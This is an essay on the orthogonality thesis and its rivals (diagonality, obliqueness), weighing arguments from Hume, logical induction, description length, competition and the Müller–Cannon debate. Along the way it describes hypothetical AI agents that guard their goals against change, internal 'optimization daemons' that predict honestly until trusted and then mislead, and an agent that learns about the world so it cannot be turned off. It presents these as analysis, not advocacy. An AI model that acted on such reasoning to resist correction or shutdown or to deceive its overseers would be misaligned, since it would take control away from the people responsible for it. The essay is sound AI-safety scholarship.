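If an agent's goal is defined in terms of the agent's own concepts, making the agent more intelligent may affect the goal by improving those concepts. On one view, this effect is negligible, and a superintelligence could have almost any goal. On the opposite view, all sufficiently intelligent agents would end up wanting the same thing.

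### The competing theses

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the view that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final (or terminal) goal the *orthogonality thesis*. By intelligence, he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that strongly wants to be stupid and can alter itself won't stay intelligent for long.

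The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. It does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal, or that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally likely. The name is misleading because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, there could be an arbitrarily intelligent agent that pursues it. A goal is tractable if it is feasible to work out which actions would achieve it. Making paperclips is tractable, but making the number of apples on a table both odd and even is not. The strong form adds that the agent need not be complicated, inefficient or defective. On this view, the only difficulty in having an intelligent agent pursue a goal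 is working out how to achieve it.

Yudkowsky intends the orthogonality thesis as a substantive claim, not one that is true by definition. It would count against the thesis if an agent could easily work out how to make paperclips but had special trouble continuing to want them, or building successors that wanted them. The test he proposes in the comments is whether a paperclip maximizer could be 95% as efficient a thinker as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano had expected a stricter test, in which the efficiency approaches 100% as agents become more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was too high even if the test required only 50% efficiency.

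The *diagonality thesis* is the opposite claim, that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who describes a "diagonal" between intelligence and goals. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects both diagonality and strong orthogonality. Her *obliqueness thesis* is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same. She guesses that the truth is close to the diagonal, but says it's unclear what the angle between intelligence and goals would measure.

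| Thesis | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Weak orthogonality | A proof that no highly intelligent agent could have some tractable goal |
| Strong orthogonality | A cost of having a goal beyond the cost of working out how to achieve it |
| Diagonality | Extremely intelligent agents that permanently want different things |
| Obliqueness | A realistic way to divide agents into beliefs that converge and goals that intelligence leaves alone |

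### Reason, desire and the price of paperclips

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Hume concluded that a person could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without making a mistake in reasoning. If he was right, intelligence can improve an agent's beliefs without giving it new final goals.

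Bostrom draws support from Hume but doesn't depend on him. Even if some beliefs motivate everyone who holds them, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

Yudkowsky's best argument starts with what people could already do if aliens credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip anyone made. People would need to know how many paperclips a given policy π would produce and which policy would produce the most, and both are ordinary questions of fact. They would study metallurgy, build factories and keep themselves fed, and the silliness of the goal would not make them worse at engineering.

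Neither question mentions the payment, so an unpaid agent could answer both in the same way and carry out the best policy simply because it produces the most paperclips. The agent would not need to value science separately, since it could see as well as anyone that research leads to more paperclips later. Yudkowsky infers that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as an equally intelligent agent that wants the money.

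Such an agent would also have a reason to keep its goal. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill them if he took it. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to become an agent that cares about ecosystems, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom lists some exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goal to win the trust of trading partners, or delete a part of its utility function that takes up memory and will almost never matter.

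The argument from payment makes the weak form very plausible. It is less conclusive for the strong form, because the payment helps settle what counts as a paperclip. If the paid workers are unsure whether a plastic clip counts, they can ask what the aliens will pay for. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can consult only its own concept of a paperclip. Taylor adds that the workers' beliefs about the aliens function as a goal, much as beliefs and utilities could be swapped in the umbrella example. More intelligent workers would revise those beliefs, for instance about which aliens are honest.

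Some other arguments for independence are weaker than they look. One is that the space of possible minds is so large that it probably contains minds with almost any goal, but the same reasoning suggests that it contains superintelligences that think 2 + 2 = 5. Another relies on exact formulas for ideal agents, into which a designer can insert any utility function. These formulas establish independence for agents with unlimited computing power but, as Christiano objects, they don't show that a real agent could pursue an arbitrary goal efficiently.

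### The case for obliqueness

Taylor's first argument depends on the limited computing power of real agents. None can calculate exact expected utilities in a complex environment, so the preferences of less intelligent agents often fail to fit a utility function. For example, a person may prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. If they start with coffee, they will pay a penny to swap it for tea, another to swap the tea for cocoa and a third to swap the cocoa for coffee, which leaves them with the drink they started with and three pence poorer. Very intelligent agents would tend to avoid such losses, so their preferences should come closer to fitting a utility function. If so, an agent's preferences depend on its intelligence, which contradicts strong orthogonality.

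Ruling out circular preferences restricts the form of an agent's preferences but hardly affects their content. A very intelligent agent may have to rank paperclips, staples and prime numbers in a consistent order, but it can put any of them first. Defenders of orthogonality can also say that circular preferences are not goals in the relevant sense. A critic on Arbital replies that if understanding more rules out circular preferences, it may also rule out other goals that nobody has thought to exclude. The orthogonality thesis would become empty if "any goal" meant "any goal that a highly intelligent agent can have".

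#### A market in mathematical beliefs

Taylor's next argument uses *logical induction*, a procedure that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market. Computer programs trade tickets that pay one dollar if a statement is true, and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets. A ticket for "the billionth digit of √17 is 7" might trade at ten cents until the prover works out the digit. Programs that spot patterns make money and gain influence over the prices. The procedure is much too slow for practical use, but in the long run its prices become consistent with one another and with every theorem.

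Some statements are *undecidable*, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them, so the theorem prover never settles bets on them. The prices still approach a limit, but the limit can depend on the market's setup, so prices for the same statement may differ permanently between two such markets. Taylor takes this as evidence against diagonality.

These prices also change as trading continues. Suppose a ticket for an undecidable statement costs 60 cents, and so does a ticket for its negation. A program can sell one of each for $1.20 and owe at most a dollar, because only one of the two can ever pay out. Such sales push the prices down until they add up to a dollar. So beliefs about undecidable statements can change, unlike an ideal goal, but they aren't certain to converge on one answer as an ideal belief would.

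Taylor then imagines adding symbols for utility to the market's mathematical language. The market's judgements about what is good would change along with its other judgements, and there would be no obvious way to separate changes of value from changes of belief. Researchers at MIRI had tried and failed to get the same results by updating a fixed set of initial probabilities, an approach that would have made such a separation more plausible.

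Whether the goal changes depends on how the designers define the new symbols. If an axiom defines utility as the number of paperclips, the market only learns how many paperclips each plan would produce. This changes its estimates without changing its goal, as when the cleaning robot learned that cleaning doesn't destroy dirt. If the axioms don't cover some cases, the market has to fill the gaps, and Taylor's description seems right. Most goals about the real world probably do leave some cases uncovered, as the diamond maximizer's did when it learned about carbon-14.

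#### Takeovers from inside

An agent with separate beliefs and values may also lose control to one of its own parts. Some designs make predictions by searching through a vast number of programs. With enough computing power, the search might find a program that is itself an agent with a different goal. That program could predict accurately until the system relied on it, then give false predictions that served its own goal. Such programs are called *optimization daemons*. Taylor holds that simple divisions into beliefs and values tend to produce them, and that any successful division would look very different from the simple ones. From this she concludes that a realistic version of orthogonality will be hard to find.

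The failure of simple designs does not show that careful ones must fail, and an agent that wants paperclips has reason to guard against a takeover. Even a successful takeover would leave an intelligent system with a goal its designers never chose, which weak orthogonality allows. The threat to the strong form is more serious. Christiano suggests that it may take constant effort to stop internal processes from spreading for their own sake, and that an agent with simple values might save some of this effort by letting its character drift. Keeping a chosen goal would then take effort unrelated to working out how to achieve it, which by Yudkowsky's own rule would count against the strong form.

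#### Symmetries and new concepts

Reflection can change people's values too. Someone who cares about suffering in their own town may realise that distance makes no difference to how much people suffer, and start to care about strangers abroad. Taylor assumes that more intelligent agents notice more symmetries of this kind and adjust their values to fit them. She also finds it hard to explain the adjustment as learning new facts while the utility function stays the same.

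The evidence for this comes from humans. The person in the example probably changed their values because they already wanted to treat similar cases alike. An agent without that desire could notice that paperclips and staples are both pieces of bent wire and still want only paperclips. Recognising a symmetry changes an agent's values only if the agent cares about symmetry or if a more symmetrical goal takes less memory to store.

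Taylor argues that intelligence and goals are correlated because more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and a utility function is most naturally expressed in terms of an ontology. De Blanc tried to translate old goals into a new ontology, but Taylor doubts that any satisfactory method exists. She thinks paperclips are most natural as a goal for agents of about human intelligence. A worm with 302 neurons has no concept of them, and an agent that thinks in terms of fundamental physics might find them an odd thing to single out.

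*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) suggests that people survive large changes of ontology because the brain holds many partial perspectives, which respond differently to the change and then merge. Their values drift as a result. The paper concludes that if this is the only way to survive such changes, an agent rigid enough to keep wanting paperclips could not do the science it would need to overpower humanity.

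But the essay doesn't show that it is the only way. An agent could keep an old concept alongside its new ones, as physics students keep their concepts of tables and music. This would take some memory, and some effort whenever it was unclear whether the old concept applied. Taylor's correlation is enough to refute strict independence, but a goal that seems unnatural to a superintelligence is still a possible goal. Strong orthogonality is seriously challenged only if keeping such a goal takes a lot of memory or effort.

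### How many bits a goal adds

Taylor interprets the strong form as a claim about description length. Let *I* be everything in the agent except its goal, including its world model and its method of planning, and let *G* be the goal. If the two are independent, then

$$K(I,G)\approx K(I)+K(G)$$

where *K* is again Kolmogorov complexity. The general rule, apart from small corrections, is

$$K(I,G)\approx K(I)+K(G\mid I)$$

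where *K*(*G* | *I*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *G* when it has *I* as an input. The two formulas agree only if knowing the rest of the agent does not help to describe its goal.

An agent's world model can often shorten the description of its goal. Suppose a diamond maximizer takes 10 million bits to describe without its goal, its world model contains about a million concepts, and defining diamond from scratch takes 5,000 bits. If diamond is already one of the agent's concepts, the goal can be specified by that concept's position in the list. This takes 20 bits, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million, plus a few more for "maximize". The whole agent then takes about 10,000,020 bits instead of 10,005,000. If the agent lacks the concept, the full definition is still needed.

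What an agent knows affects which goals take few extra bits to specify, and more intelligent agents know more, which counts against strict independence. A process that favours short descriptions would therefore tend to produce agents whose goals concern things they already understand. Those goals wouldn't necessarily converge. Paperclips, diamonds and human approval might each take 20 bits, in which case the process wouldn't favour any one of them over the others.

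The same saving supports the hope that designers could retarget an agent's search by pointing it at a concept. But a short pointer may still be hard to find, because designers would have to discover which of the million positions in the list holds the right concept. A goal that combined 50 concepts would need a pointer of about 1,000 bits, which is still short. If no combination of concepts fully expressed the goal, designers would have to supply the missing part themselves.

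Yudkowsky could accept all this, because the strong form only denies that an unusual goal makes an agent more complicated than it needs to be, and shared concepts make the agent simpler. The strong form would be in doubt if an agent's description had to be longer than the descriptions of its parts combined. This could happen if no efficient planner worked for every goal, so that each goal needed its own heuristics. Christiano raises a similar possibility, that a system's behaviour has to reflect its goal at some level of organisation. If so, a system with a complicated goal would have to do slightly more work than one with a simple goal.

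Description length also does not measure speed. AIXI has a very short formula, but no computer can evaluate it. An agent with an odd goal might likewise have a short description but run too slowly to compete.

### Whether competition favours intelligence as a goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that an extremely intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality. But it disputes that arbitrary goals would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. Like Land, it predicts that goals that promote intelligence itself will have an advantage.

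The essay argues that keeping a fixed goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. To keep wanting paperclips, an agent has to translate the concept into each new ontology and reject any change to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. It also has to defend itself against rivals that pursue general capability directly and don't have these burdens. The essay also argues that means become ends over time, and its examples come from people, whose evolved desires to explore and gain status have led to rockets, category theory and expeditions to Antarctica.

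How much the disadvantage matters depends on its size and how long it lasts. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and each year the paperclip maximizer's resources are multiplied by a factor 1% smaller than its rival's. After 100 years it has 37% as much as the rival, and after 1,000 years less than a hundredth of a percent. In a single short race, such a disadvantage may hardly matter. In the comments on Arbital, Christiano considers two projects whose productivity varies randomly by about a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap would have about a 48% chance of being more productive than the other.

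An agent that won early might eliminate its rivals and end the competition. The essay calls this the strongest objection, and replies that such an agent would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate threats. That is true, but a paperclip maximizer would have the same reason to do these things well, so the reply doesn't show that the winner would have to value intelligence for its own sake.

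An agent that valued intelligence would also face problems when its concepts changed. It would have to decide whether more intelligence meant proving more theorems, predicting more accurately, controlling more matter or something else. These could diverge as the sorting robot's versions of "red object" did. The essay's supposedly natural goal may therefore need as much translation into new concepts as the goal of making paperclips.

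A defender of orthogonality replied that the argument does not address the thesis. Both of Yudkowsky's forms of the thesis concern what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, and competition will obviously produce some goals more often than others. This reply defends the thesis but makes it less useful in practice, because developers train networks without that understanding. They need to know which goals their methods tend to produce, and knowing that a paperclip maximizer is possible helps little with that.

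The essay says it would count against its view if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes of ontology, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence. It reports no experiments on either question, so its prediction remains a conjecture.

### Whether a general intelligence would reconsider its goal

In the peer-reviewed paper *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object to a common argument that superintelligent AI threatens human survival. Its premises are that superintelligence is a realistic prospect that would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The first refers to *general* intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds,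 and the second to *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon doubt that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout the argument would help. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to see this as a waste of a life. A system that surpassed people at nearly everything should be able to do the same. If the argument is only about instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the system would be dangerous in the way the argument requires. Programs that play chess or Go are already superhuman, for example, but they represent nothing beyond the board.

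Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because every kind of reasoning can serve some goal. A sufficiently capable Go player would have a reason to learn about the world beyond the board, since it cannot win if someone turns it off. It could think about ethics too, but it would have only its current goal as a standard for judging whether another goal would be better. A paperclip maximizer would ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and the answer would nearly always be the goal it already has.

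In exceptional cases, an agent has reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that orders the paperclip maximizer to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The more powerful AI will destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds if the maximizer refuses, but will make and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximizer agrees. The paperclip maximizer changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

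The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximizer could not also change its goal after seeing that ecosystems are more valuable. Häggström replied that its goal would then never have been simply to maximize paperclips, but to make them until something worthier came along. The reply is consistent, but it makes the claim hard to test, because one can redescribe any change of goal as the pursuit of a more complicated goal. As with the planner and the reward function, we can't tell from behaviour alone which description is right.

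Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, can argue that there is a standard outside the agent's goal. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that a sufficiently intelligent and rational agent would discover that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would act accordingly. After considering objections, it puts the probability of the orthogonality thesis at about 50%.

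Bostrom had already allowed that a fully rational agent might understand the moral facts and feel bound to act on them. But an agent could be excellent at prediction and planning without being fully rational in that sense. He illustrates this with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning so that his pains fall on Tuesdays.

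Müller and Cannon's argument is stronger if advanced systems turn out to resemble people more than paperclip maximizers. Häggström suggests that people revise their goals partly because they don't clearly know what those goals are. A trained network may not clearly know its goal either, since training doesn't label the goal or necessarily put it in one place. Such a system might reconsider its goal, but it wouldn't necessarily settle on one that people would welcome.

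### Which kind of separation each argument concerns

An agent's goals could be separate from its ontology in three senses. Any goal could be combined with any ontology, the goals could be stated without using the agent's own concepts, or the goals could stay the same when the ontology changes. The arguments about orthogonality mostly concern the first and third senses.

| Argument | Kind of separation | How it bears on it |
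|---|---|---|
| Hume on desire, and payment for paperclips | Free combination | For: good reasoning is compatible with many goals |
| Gandhi's pill | Stability | For, but only against changes the agent can foresee and refuse |
| Limited agents | Free combination | Against, for the form of preferences more than their content |
| Logical induction | Stability | Against, where the definition of the goal leaves cases open |
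| Takeovers from inside | Free combination and stability | Against simple designs with a separate goal |
| Symmetries | Stability | Against, for agents that care about symmetry |
| Ontology change | Free combination and stability | Against, by making some goals unnatural or costly to keep |
| Description length | Free combination | Against strict independence, since familiar concepts make cheaper goals |
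| Competition | Stability | Against, if keeping an arbitrary goal is costly and the competition lasts |
| Reflection and moral facts | Free combination and stability | Against, if understanding alone can motivate a change of goal |

None of these arguments shows that anyone could state a superintelligence's goal without using its concepts. The short pointer comes closest, but it is short only because it refers to a concept the agent already has. Even if strong orthogonality is true, a superintelligence could have a goal that is simple in the agent's concepts but that no person could put into words.
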